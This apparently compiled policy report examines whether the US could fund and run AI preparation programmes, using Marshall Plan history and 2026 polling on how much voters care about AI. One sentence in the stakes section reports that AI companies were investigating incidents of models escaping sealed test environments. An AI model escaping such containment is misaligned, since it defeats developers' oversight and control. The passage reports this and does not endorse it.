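# Can governments pass and run large programmes to prepare for AI? Attention, proposals and institutional limits

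## What is being proposed, and what it means for it to be feasible

Since 2025 journalists, technology companies, legislators and think tanks have called for large government programmes to prepare for artificial intelligence (AI), which may affect jobs and endanger national security. A preparation programme here means one that spends public money to get workers, infrastructure and security institutions ready. On 25 June 2025 the American news site Axios (2025) published one such call, a column headed "An AI Marshall Plan", named after the US aid programme that helped rebuild Western Europe from 1948 to 1951. The columnists, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, wrote that chief executives, Silicon Valley and a few experts inside government saw AI as an opportunity and a threat that warranted a similar effort, while most of the country, including Congress, "shrugs".

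VandeHei and Allen drew four proposals from conversations with scores of executives and officials. One is an American-led alliance of countries that would follow American rules on AI and pool what the industry needs, including rare earth minerals. They imagined Canada, all of Europe, Japan, South Korea and India allied against China, and reported that many executives could not understand why President Trump had been alienating Canada and Europe.

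The column takes its title from its proposal for a domestic Marshall Plan. Part of the plan is to build the data, chips, energy and infrastructure that producing AI requires. The rest is social. Scott Rosenberg, an Axios editor, described the need as "a combination of the Marshall Plan, the GI Bill, the New Deal". The Marshall Plan gave aid to Europe, the GI Bill's benefits sent American veterans to college after the Second World War, and the New Deal provided relief and public works in the 1930s. The most specific suggestion is that the federal government work more closely with states and schools to rebuild job training and education after high school in every state. VandeHei and Allen did not say what this would cost or which agency would run it.

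The proposed "congressional kill switch" is a special committee with members from both parties and both chambers, like the one that oversaw nuclear weapons from the 1940s to the 1970s. Its members would hold top-secret clearance and examine large language models, the systems behind chatbots, before companies release them. They would also warn Congress and the public about threatened jobs, teach their colleagues about the technology, and monitor models that might escape human control. Despite the label, none of these duties includes the power to switch anything off. Under the last proposal, chief executives would be asked to pay for training and AI access for their workers, and to look for new lines of business that could replace lost jobs.

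VandeHei and Allen wrote that none of the four proposals requires regulation or dramatic shifts, only far more awareness. That is plausible for the committee and the company training, but a programme on the scale of the New Deal would be a dramatic shift.

The shrug dates from mid-2025. A year later, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School could still tell *The Atlantic* that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force (*J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine*, 2026). By autumn 2026 senators had introduced several bills, and on 24 November *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the risks of AI as a "today problem", if not a crisis.

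### The stakes in December 2026

AI systems now write software, do much of the work of junior office staff, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, which has raised fears about jobs. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within a few years. Almost every chief executive VandeHei and Allen spoke to was slowing or freezing hiring in departments where AI might take over. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, feared a level of unemployment that could destabilise the country and its democracy.

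The security fears come partly from inside the industry. In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) carried reporting by Madison Mills, who had talked to more than two dozen sources. She found that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, though some insiders thought the problem could be fixed. Two months earlier, *Johnson's mega-meeting* (Nichols, 2026) reported that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including cases of models escaping the sealed environments where developers test them. It also cited a warning from AI pioneers that the technology might improve itself too fast for governments to respond.

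Others expect a slower or gentler change. According to Briefly's *Behind the Curtain*, the White House expects AI to make workers more productive without replacing them, and jobs to appear in fields such as manufacturing and construction. Firms also need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, so what a system can do in a test is a poor basis for predicting when layoffs will happen. As of October 2026, AI had not caused widespread unemployment, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), a research paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, grants that the pace and size of the disruption are uncertain but argues that this does not justify inaction.

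### Rules, subsidies and preparation

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told VandeHei and Allen in 2025 that competing with China would take controls on advanced AI chips, investment in research and development, and investment in workforce training. Public argument often treats these three kinds of policy as one.

Chip controls and the guardrails that state legislatures have passed are rules, which limit what companies may build, sell or release. Money for research and development is a subsidy, as is any other public help that makes AI cheaper or faster to build. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described technology companies as unable to grow without government help in getting more energy, data and chips, and the government as unable to beat China without the companies. Workforce training is preparation, which changes how ready the rest of society is for AI without changing the technology.

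Three bills from the autumn of 2026 show what preparation looks like as legislation:

- Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies and put the money into an "AI Horizon Fund" for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net.
- Senator Ron Wyden's bill, as Blake described it, would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and let them run for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent. The current standard is up to 26 weeks.
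- The bill covered by Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. If AI caused mass unemployment, the revenue would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

These categories overlap. A tax on tokens raises money for workers but also makes AI more expensive to use, so it acts a little like a restriction. The domestic Marshall Plan of 2025 was half subsidy and half preparation. The distinction still helps in counting support, because a legislator who votes for power lines to data centres has not promised any help to laid-off workers. Hostility to the industry doesn't amount to support for preparation either. Two days before the midterm elections of November 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, forecast that Washington would be harsher on AI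 companies, but this could lead to rules or taxes without any preparation.

Rules and subsidies matter to preparation programmes mainly because they compete with them for legislators' time and votes. Much of the argument in Congress has been about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. By June 2025 the House had passed a ten-year restriction on state AI rules, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, who wanted government to use "a light touch", expected some version to survive. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that Republican opposition defeated it, and describes a new deal as unlikely when Congress struggles to pass even uncontroversial bills. The White House tried again, and by June 2026 it was negotiating a package that combined preemption with measures on child safety and deepfakes (Axios, 2026). In late September, according to Nichols,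 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, was refusing to call members back into session, saying they had nothing on AI ready to pass.

### Feasibility as a chain of tasks

The political feasibility of a preparation programme is the chance that a government can adopt it, fund it, carry it out and keep it in place, under existing institutions and within a stated time. *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (Dror, 1969) had already defined the term in three connected ways: as an actor's ability to influence and implement policies, as a probability distribution for each policy option, and as a range of options that shifts with time.

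A proposal must be specific before anyone can estimate how likely it is to happen. Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, asked whether the world can still keep warming below 1.5°C, and argued that any answer must first specify three things: feasibility of what, when and where, and for whom. "An AI Marshall Plan" doesn't specify what would be done. Wyden's proposal for 52 weeks of benefits at 8.5 per cent unemployment is specific enough that one could estimate its probability given a deadline.

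Philosophers also disagree about whether unwillingness can make an action infeasible. *Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, calls a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. The philosopher David Estlund points out that you could easily dance like a chicken in front of your boss, though you almost certainly never will. He concludes that an action is feasible if a person who tried, and did not give up, would tend to succeed. On that view, legislators cannot call a programme infeasible just because they are unwilling to pass it. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, replies that people use judgements of feasibility for several purposes, including assigning blame, predicting and comparing options, and that no single definition has to serve them all. This report's definition, given above, is for predicting. If Congress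 could pass a worker fund next month but does not want to, that unwillingness makes the fund less feasible in the predictive sense, but it does not make members of Congress any less open to blame.

Six tasks stand between a proposal and a working programme.

| Task | Complete when | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Legislators give the problem time that other problems want | Worried voters, empty calendar |
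| Content | Someone has drafted measures precise enough to enact | Slogans without legal text |
| Timing | Help starts about when the harm does | Aid years late, or spending on a harm that never came |
| Money | A law provides funds and later laws renew them | A programme on paper with nothing in its account |
| Votes | Both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it | A bill that dies in committee or on the floor |
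| Delivery | Agencies get the help to the people it is for | Backlogs and unspent funds |

Suppose each of the six tasks has an 80 per cent chance of going well, independently of the others. The chance that all six go well is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. A programme can therefore be likely to succeed at each task and still fail about three times out of four. Raising the chance for each task to 90 per cent brings the overall chance to only 53 per cent.

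Political scientists know this argument from a book by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky about a federal project in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration was meant to create permanent jobs for minority workers by helping to build an aircraft hangar and a terminal. As *The EDA in Oakland* retells the case, Congress had provided the money, local leaders seemed to support the project and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", namely that people repeatedly had to reach agreements and then keep them.

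Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested their model and found that its gloomy result depends on its assumptions, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy. The 80 per cent used above has no empirical basis either. It illustrates how chances combine and is not an estimate for any real bill.

The weakest assumption is that the tasks are independent. The calculation should multiply the chance of each task given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and those chances rise and fall together. For example, a programme might be equally likely to come up in a year of crisis or a quiet one, with each task having a 95 per cent chance of success in a crisis and 65 per cent in a quiet year. The average is still 80 per cent, but all six tasks would succeed 74 per cent of the time in a crisis and 8 per cent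 in a quiet year. The overall chance would be about 41 per cent, well above the 26 per cent calculated by assuming independence, and nearly all of it would come from the crisis years.

Success at one task can also make another harder. A tax on AI companies may fund a programme but also lead the industry to lobby against it. If that cuts the chance of winning the votes from 80 to 50 per cent, the chance of succeeding at every task drops from 26 to 16 per cent. Similarly, a law that Congress writes in a hurry may be easy to pass but very hard to run. But sponsors can try again if a bill fails. A bill with a 50 per cent chance of passing in one two-year Congress has a 75 per cent chance over two, if the attempts are independent.

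### Who holds which power in the United States

No single office controls all six tasks. Congress makes federal law, and only Congress can provide federal money. Its two chambers are the House of Representatives, whose 435 members all face election every two years, and the Senate, where each state has two members with six-year terms. Both chambers must pass the same text, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. He also directs the federal agencies, but only within the laws and budgets Congress has given them.

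A president can therefore start a lot alone but finish little without Congress. An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI Action Plan needs support from Congress*, applies this point to subsidies. It says Trump can promise data centres faster permits, but each exemption invites a lawsuit unless Congress writes it into law, and computing for university researchers depends on Congress to fund it. When the White House sent Congress four pages of AI recommendations in March 2026, Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) judged that passing anything like them would be incredibly hard, even with Republicans controlling both chambers, because the disagreements did not follow party lines. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), written when AI executives were bringing Congress sweeping plans of their own, pointed out that Congress had already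 got stuck in the same way over privacy and social media.

The states largely administer unemployment insurance, so benefits differ considerably between them, and a federal programme for displaced workers would probably have to go through state offices. States also have their own legislatures, taxes and school systems, so they can act without the federal government. RAISE US, a non-profit that Raimondo founded with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, chose that route in June 2026. Boak reported that it had more than $500 million in initial funding and was seeking partners among states and large employers rather than in the federal government, beginning with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah.

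## How the Marshall Plan was passed and run

The Marshall Plan began with as little detail as the AI proposals that now borrow its name. On 5 June 1947 the secretary of state, George Marshall, said at Harvard that Europe could not recover without substantial further help. He spoke for less than eleven minutes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and named no sum or agency. He offered American support for a European programme "so far as it may be practical for us to do so". Ten months later Congress had passed a law with a first-year budget, a new agency and sixteen participating countries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) observes that people who call for new Marshall Plans usually want the success or scale of the first one but adopt few of its details.

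### The European request

By 1947 industry in much of Western Europe was producing as much as before the war, but countries had financed the recovery by running down their stocks and foreign assets. Farms still produced less than in 1938. Above all, Europe sold too little to the United States to earn the dollars it needed for American food, fuel and machinery, a shortfall officials called the dollar gap. Large Communist parties in France and Italy threatened to come to power.

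Marshall wanted the Europeans to agree on a plan before the Americans offered money. The Soviet Union walked out of the first talks and the governments it dominated stayed away, but sixteen others met in Paris on 12 July 1947. American officials worried that the Europeans would simply list what they wanted, so the State Department set conditions for accepting their report, including production targets, stable currencies, lower trade barriers and a permanent joint organisation. According to *The Marshall Plan* (Johnson, 1966), a dissertation that follows the bill through Congress, the September report showed that the sixteen countries and western Germany expected a four-year deficit of $22.4 billion with the American continent. They hoped that the World Bank and other lenders would cover about $3 billion of it, leaving about $19 billion for the United States.

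### Making the case at home

President Truman, a Democrat, faced a Republican Congress and an election in 1948. The United States had already sent Europe about $11 billion in relief since the war. In June 1947, after talking to Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Truman set up three committees to find out what the country could afford.

Julius Krug, the interior secretary, led a survey of natural resources that involved as many as 300 officials. They concluded that the country could supply the aid, though this would strain supplies of wheat, steel, coal and fertiliser. Edwin Nourse and the Council of Economic Advisers studied prices and production, and found that the economy had already borne a larger export surplus that spring than the plan would require. The third committee, under the commerce secretary, Averell Harriman, brought in business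 executives, union leaders and academics. It estimated the cost at $12 billion to $17 billion and recommended an independent agency with yearly review by Congress. The Harriman committee was the most influential because its members were not officials, although Johnson points out that a State Department group supplied much of the substance of its report.

Congress also sent its own members to study conditions in Europe. The House appointed a committee of nineteen, led in practice by Christian Herter of Massachusetts, which left on 28 August and returned on 10 October. Other committees went too, and by autumn more than 200 members of Congress had visited. Herter's work annoyed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which largely ignored his studies and his bill, but his reports came out in time for the first vote on aid. France, Italy and Austria were running out of money for food and fuel, so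 Truman called a special session in November. Congress took a month to provide $522 million to get them through the winter. The Senate passed this interim aid by 83 votes to 6, but it also removed a reference to a general recovery programme, and many senators said their votes committed them to nothing more.

The public was slower to respond. In July 1947, according to the Library of Congress exhibition *For European Recovery*, 51 per cent of Americans had not heard of the plan. Of those who had, 57 per cent approved, though they did not want to pay new taxes for it. Cabinet members toured the country giving speeches. Late in the year, a private Citizens' Committee for the Marshall Plan began work under two former secretaries of war, Henry Stimson and Robert Patterson. The committee had more than 300 prominent members. It circulated petitions in congressional districts, supplied articles to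 small newspapers and prepared material for witnesses at hearings.

By November, 61 per cent had heard of the plan. Of these, 47 per cent approved, 15 per cent disapproved and the rest had no opinion. Supporters therefore made up about 29 per cent of all respondents, compared with about 28 per cent in July. If the questions were comparable, the campaign had made the plan better known without adding many supporters. Endorsements from farm groups, unions, churches, veterans and women's organisations may have mattered more. Johnson found no great public demand for the plan, but he thought that many reluctant members of Congress voted yes because they feared voters would punish them otherwise.

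Salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others, also rose late. In February 1948 a third of respondents thought foreign policy was the country's most important problem. The figure reached 73 per cent in April, after Congress had passed the bill and shortly before Italy's election.

### Vandenberg's bargain and the votes

Truman sent his proposal to Congress on 19 December 1947. He asked for $17 billion over four and a quarter years, including $6.8 billion for the first fifteen months. Vandenberg insisted on removing the $17 billion total, because one Congress cannot bind the next and a broken promise would do more harm than no promise. He then replaced the $6.8 billion for fifteen months with $5.3 billion for twelve. This lowered the monthly rate by less than 3 per cent, from $453 million to $442 million, though it looked like a large cut.

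Vandenberg also changed who would run the programme. Truman's bill put the aid administrator under the secretary of state wherever foreign policy was involved, but many Republicans distrusted the State Department. Vandenberg asked the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, to design an alternative, and its study became the basis of the compromise. He and a colleague had also learned that a wartime agreement required British consent before the United States could use the atomic bomb. They warned that the aid bill would fail unless this changed, and the administration renegotiated the agreement in January 1948.

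The two committees heard nearly 200 witnesses, most of them in favour. In late February, as the Senate committee was finishing its work, Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. The Congressional Research Service attributes the plan's success to the coup, preparation and bipartisanship. Johnson doubts that the bill would have survived largely intact without worsening relations with the Soviet Union. But he also judged that when the hearings opened in January, before the coup, some version was already very likely to reach the floor. The coup therefore probably contributed more to the programme's size and speed than to its existence.

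Opponents in the Senate, mainly Republicans from the Midwest, came closest to damaging the bill on 12 March. Robert Taft of Ohio moved to cut the first year from $5.3 billion to $4.3 billion and lost by 56 votes to 31. Republicans split 24 to 23 against him. Taft called the programme "completely without economic justification", according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *U.S. Senate Passes Aid Bill for Europe* (1948), but he thought the battle against communism justified it and voted for the final bill. The Senate passed it by 69 votes to 17 on 13 March. Those in favour were 31 Republicans and 38 Democrats, according to the news agency NZPA's dispatch *Passed by Senate*. The House followed on 31 March by 329 votes to 74, with Republicans voting 171 to 61 in favour and Democrats 158 to 11, according to Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2026). Truman signed the law on 3 April.

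The law only authorised the spending. Congress had to appropriate the money separately, and its first appropriation was smaller.

| Stage | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| European request, September 1947 | about $19 billion | four years |
| Harriman committee, November 1947 | $12–17 billion | four years |
| Truman's request, December 1947 | $17 billion | four and a quarter years |
| First part of Truman's request | $6.8 billion | first 15 months |
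| Authorisation, April 1948 | $5.3 billion | 12 months |
| First appropriation, 1948 | $4 billion | 15 months, or 12 if needed |
| Funds actually available by June 1949 | $6.2 billion | first 15 months |
| Total aid | $13.3 billion | April 1948 to June 1952 |

A supplementary appropriation and authority to make loans closed most of the gap, so in the first fifteen months the agency had about 91 per cent of what Truman had asked for. The whole programme cost about $143 billion in 2017 dollars.

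### The terms that won votes

The new Economic Cooperation Administration was separate from the State Department, and its head could take disagreements with the secretary of state to the president. Republican leaders in Congress wanted a businessman from their own party to run it, and Truman chose Paul Hoffman, president of the car maker Studebaker and a member of Harriman's committee. Because the agency was new, Congress could exempt it from many of the rules that slowed hiring and purchasing elsewhere in government. The arrangement therefore made the programme easier to run, as well as winning Republican votes.

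Yearly funding let sceptics vote for one year of aid without committing to four. But Congress had to authorise and appropriate money three more times, and each vote put the programme at risk. Congress also set up a joint committee to watch the spending. The plan was due to end in June 1952, and the administration made clear from the start that aid would shrink. Direct appropriations fell from $5.1 billion in the first fifteen months to $3.6 billion the next year and $2.2 billion the year after. After the Korean War began in 1950, rearmament took a growing share of the aid, and the agency closed about six months early.

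American producers had their own reasons to support the plan, since Europeans spent about 70 per cent of the agency's dollars in the United States. The law also required half of the goods to travel on American ships and a quarter of the wheat to be shipped as flour, which gave work to American mills. Concessions to American industries made the plan more expensive. The administration had wanted to save money by lending surplus government ships to the Europeans, but shipping companies and maritime unions got the Senate to remove that provision.

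Each recipient signed an agreement to raise production, steady its currency and report on its use of the aid. The agency could enforce these promises, and in April 1950 it withheld aid from Greece. Some Americans wanted much stricter terms. The National Association of Manufacturers would have prohibited new nationalisations that harmed private enterprise. Senator Joseph Ball proposed an amendment to make recipients set realistic exchange rates, but the Senate rejected it by 53 votes to 19.

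The agency's main influence over spending inside Europe came through counterpart funds. Suppose a French mill bought $1 million of American wheat under a grant. The agency paid the American seller in dollars. The mill paid in francs, and the French government put francs worth $1 million into a special account. Five per cent of the account could cover the agency's expenses in Europe or buy scarce raw materials for the United States. France could spend the rest on projects such as power stations and railways if the agency approved them.

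France's gain from abroad was the wheat, since the francs paid for it were already circulating in France and made the country no richer. But selling the wheat took spending power out of an inflationary economy and gave the government money for investment, though the agency could veto its use. By the end of 1951 these accounts had received the equivalent of $8.6 billion. The agency had approved the use of about $7.6 billion, including $4.8 billion for investment and $2 billion for reducing public debt. Britain used its fund to reduce debt, which left the Americans little say over British policy.

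### How much the aid did

By the end of 1951 industrial production in the participating countries was 35 per cent above its 1938 level, against a target of 30 per cent. Farm output was up 11 per cent, short of its 15 per cent target. Average national output rose by about a third during the plan. Europe recovered while it received the aid, but these figures don't show how much it would have recovered without the aid.

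Sceptics, including the historian Alan Milward and the economist Tyler Cowen, argue that the aid did little. As the Congressional Research Service summarises their case, recovery had begun before the plan, aid never exceeded 5 per cent of recipients' national output, and growth came when governments lifted wartime economic controls. One statistical study found only a weak link between the aid a country received and its growth. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, the aid equalled about 3 per cent of recipients' combined national income and added less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

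Defenders answer that the size of the aid matters less than what it could buy. Europe could print francs and lire but not the dollars it needed for imports, and a factory without imported coal or cotton loses output worth far more than the missing material. They also argue that aid let governments balance budgets and lower trade barriers without cutting living standards as sharply, so some of the growth that sceptics credit to reform may depend on the aid too. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a shortage of dollars was the main limit on recovery, and whether governments would have made the same reforms without help. The earlier $11 billion suggests that money alone was not enough, since it was nearly as large as the Marshall Plan and Europe was still in crisis afterwards.

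### Testing the analogy with AI

Advocates of an AI Marshall Plan can learn from how the original was prepared. Marshall's speech was vague, but within four months sixteen governments had estimated how much aid they needed, and within seven months Congress had a draft bill. President Truman and his cabinet campaigned for the plan. In June 2025, by contrast, VandeHei and Allen reported that President Trump barely mentioned AI or discussed it in any detail in private. An administration could repeat the preparatory work of 1947, but it would have more trouble reproducing the conditions that made the work persuasive.

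In 1947, members of Congress could visit the damage in Europe, and three governments could name the month in which their money for food would run out. AI had not caused widespread unemployment by October 2026, so there is no comparable damage to visit or deadline to cite. But much of the case for the Marshall Plan was also a forecast. Western Europe had not gone Communist, and officials needed thousands of pages of evidence to persuade Congress that a partial recovery was about to fail.

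The recipients were also abroad, which made the plan harder to sell. Opponents told teachers and disabled veterans that Europe would get money meant for them. Workers displaced by AI would be American voters, so a domestic programme has an advantage here. But it lacks partners like the sixteen recipient governments, which collected the data, agreed on a joint request and carried out much of the work. State governments are the nearest substitute, and they have made no such joint request.

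The Marshall Plan had a named enemy, although Marshall said that the policy was "not against any country or doctrine". Having an enemy helped so much that Taft voted for the programme even though he rejected its economics. For AI, the obvious equivalent enemy is China. VandeHei and Allen wrote that both Trump and Joe Biden saw beating China to superhuman AI as an existential battle. That rivalry is a strong argument for chips, power stations and security work, but a much weaker one for helping office workers who lose their jobs to an American company's software.

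The planners of 1947 knew roughly what to buy. Europe had skilled workers, factories and institutions that had functioned before, and it needed food, fuel, materials and machines to restart them. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, a gap Nathaniel Persily described to The Atlantic. Planners of a retraining programme have to predict which jobs will still need people, a guess that shipping coal in 1948 did not require. The analogy therefore holds partly for the security half of an AI programme and poorly for the half that concerns jobs.

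### The New Deal and the GI Bill

The other two precedents in the Axios column dealt with Americans' own livelihoods. When Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, about a quarter of the labour force was unemployed and his party had large majorities in both chambers. The damage was obvious, but the remedy was much less certain, so his administration experimented. The Supreme Court struck down the New Deal's main programme for industry in 1935. The Works Progress Administration, a public jobs agency that began the same year, employed more than three million people at its peak. The Social Security Act, also of 1935, created the joint federal and state system of unemployment insurance that Senator Wyden's bill would extend. The New Deal is thus a precedent for acting without a proven method, but Congress had the votes for it only after an economic disaster.

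The GI Bill is closer to preparation in the strict sense. Congress passed it in June 1944, during the war, because it feared mass unemployment when some fifteen million service members came home. Veterans could get tuition and living allowances, guaranteed home loans, and $20 a week for up to 52 weeks if they were out of work. Nearly eight million used the education and training benefits. Mass unemployment did not follow, and veterans drew less than a fifth of the money set aside for unemployment payments, so overestimating the danger cost the Treasury little on that part of the law. Local administration was a serious weakness, particularly in the South, where officials and institutions kept many Black veterans from using their benefits.

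In 1944, Congress knew roughly when veterans would return and could identify them by their discharge papers. It has no similar timetable for job losses from AI, and workers who lose jobs to AI have no equivalent document. Their employers may not know how much AI, weak sales or high interest rates each contributed to the cuts.

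## Measuring how much attention AI gets from voters and legislators

In an October 2026 NBC News poll, 3 per cent of voters chose AI data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Yet in November more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. Depending on which figure they cited, a senator could argue that voters hardly care about AI or that they demand action.

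### Concern, salience and vote choice

Concern is how worried people say they are once a pollster has named the issue. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a Gallup poll that is directly relevant to worker programmes. In September 2026, 27 per cent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. "Technology" covers more than AI, so the figure does not measure worry about AI alone.

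Opposition to data centres is much more common. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72 per cent opposed having an AI data centre in their community. Americans also became more worried about AI's environmental effects during the year, according to a September survey covered in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

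Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs against others. It matters more to a legislature's calendar than concern does, because time spent on one bill can't be spent on another. People can hear a lot about an issue without making it a priority. From 19 to 22 June 2026, Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm, asked 1,033 registered voters what they had recently seen, read or heard about. Forty-eight per cent had come across "a lot" about AI, against 36 per cent for health care costs. But in a Puck poll, *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 13 per cent of voters put health care among their top two issues and 4 per cent put AI there.

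AI's effect on how people vote is harder to measure than how much they fear it or how highly they rank it as an issue. An issue affects voting only if it leads some people to vote differently, or to turn out when they would have stayed at home. Someone may fear AI, rank it highly and still vote for the party they have always supported.

### How the question changes the answer

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults from 6 to 12 July 2026 and asked which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates in their district discuss. Half the sample (1,793 people) answered in their own words. The other half (1,761 people) picked from five issues or wrote in another.

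| Issue | Own words | From a list |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
| Health care | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | not on the list |
| Don't know or no answer | 27% | 2% |

Almost five times as many people chose health care when they saw it on a list as when they did not. AI was not on the list, so people who cared about it had to write it in, and at most 3 per cent gave answers that Pew grouped as "something else". If Pew had used only the list, its results would have contained no figure for AI.

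The open question better tests what is already on people's minds, but it is harder to answer, and more than a quarter of respondents named nothing. Two per cent volunteered technology or AI, the same share as named crime and more than named education or the environment. AI is missing from the main table in Pew's report on the survey, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), because the table shows only answers that at least 4 per cent of registered voters gave.

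AI can score low even when a survey lists it as an option. In its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted between 5 and 14 May, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which of 23 issues Congress should make its top priority. AI was the choice of 1 per cent. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 16 per cent, followed by government corruption with 15. Including second choices raised AI's share to 2 per cent. Navigator did not list AI in its four earlier surveys, which began in February 2025, so its figures cannot show a trend.

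Respondents choose from a long list of issues, which lowers the score of each one. Education, abortion, housing and taxes also scored 1 per cent each in May 2026. Congress can still act on an issue that few voters rank first, provided that it has a deadline and powerful sponsors. In May 2025, 2 per cent of Navigator's respondents chose taxes as the top priority. Two months later Congress passed a very large tax law, because the tax cuts of 2017 were about to expire and Republican leaders wanted to keep them.

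Pollsters can also ask people to rate each issue separately, without making them choose between issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of registered voters in Pew's survey of 28 September to 4 October called the economy very important to their vote. The survey included 3,917 registered voters (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). In July, only 29 per cent of registered voters had named an economic issue in their own words. The 55-point gap is far too large for three months of bad economic news to explain.

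Exit pollsters used a similar format when they asked whether AI data centres had been a factor. The interviewer names the issue and the voter says how much it mattered. Voters don't have to choose between issues, so one who calls data centres a "major" factor can say the same about prices, health care and democracy.

### How 1 per cent and 56 per cent can both be accurate

The 56 per cent figure comes from NBC's exit poll, as reported in Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share at over half, and adds that data centres were not the most important issue. American networks usually pool their exit polls, so both reports probably draw on the same interviews.

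After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI came last, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | 5–14 May | 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts | Pick the top priority for Congress from 23 issues | 1% AI |
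| Puck | June | Voters | Pick a first and second issue from 16 | 1% AI first, 4% in top two |
| Pew Research Center | 6–12 July | 1,793 adults | Name one issue in their own words | 2% technology or AI |
| NBC News, in Reason | October | Voters | Give the most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| Cygnal, in Mills | November | Voters | Say what drove their vote | 1% AI |
| NBC exit poll, in Gage | November | Midterm voters | Say how big a factor the issue was | 56% crucial or major |

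Two November polls about the same election gave very different figures, 1 per cent in Cygnal's poll and 56 per cent in the exit poll. The rise from Navigator's 1 per cent in May to the exit poll's 56 per cent could therefore have arisen without any change in opinion, so it doesn't show that attention grew over the summer.

Suppose 56 out of 100 voters say data centres mattered a lot to them, but only one ranks the issue first. The other 55 put prices, democracy or something else first. A pollster who asks for the single most important issue will record 1 per cent for data centres, and one who asks about major factors will record 56 per cent.

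A score of 56 per cent is not necessarily high, either. If an exit poll asked about eight issues and the average voter called five of them major factors, the average issue would score 62.5 per cent, and one with 56 per cent would be below average. The figure for AI means little without the figures for other issues on the same question. Other polls from the final week clearly show which issues led. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. In Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest.

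The questions also differed in subject. Navigator asked about artificial intelligence, while the exit poll asked about "AI and data centers", according to Gage, or "AI data centers", according to Reason and CBS News. If the second version is closer to the actual wording, many of the 56 per cent may have been thinking about their electricity bill or a data centre near their town, rather than chatbots or jobs.

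Some of the rise in attention is real, though its size is uncertain. In polls that make people choose among issues, between 1 and 3 per cent chose AI or data centres from May to November, with no steady rise. But these polls would miss even a large change lower down, such as AI rising from a typical voter's fifteenth concern to their fourth. To measure that, a pollster would have to repeat the same factor question over time. The closest available measure is Gallup's question about obsolete jobs, where concern rose from 20 to 27 per cent in a year. Reason's Christian Britschgi adds that practically nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024, so even 3 per cent is an increase.

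Britschgi also argues that polls record some concern about AI under other issues. Voters mainly fear that data centres will raise electricity prices, and someone with that fear may well choose "cost of living" when asked to pick one issue. This is plausible, since 16 per cent of voters in Navigator's survey named utilities as one of their two biggest cost problems. It is less plausible that much fear of losing work to AI is recorded under other issues. In July only 1 per cent of Pew's respondents volunteered jobs as the issue they wanted to hear about, while 14 per cent named the cost of living, wages or affordability. That is a weak political basis for a retraining programme, though it could change quickly if layoffs rose.

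### Whether AI changed votes

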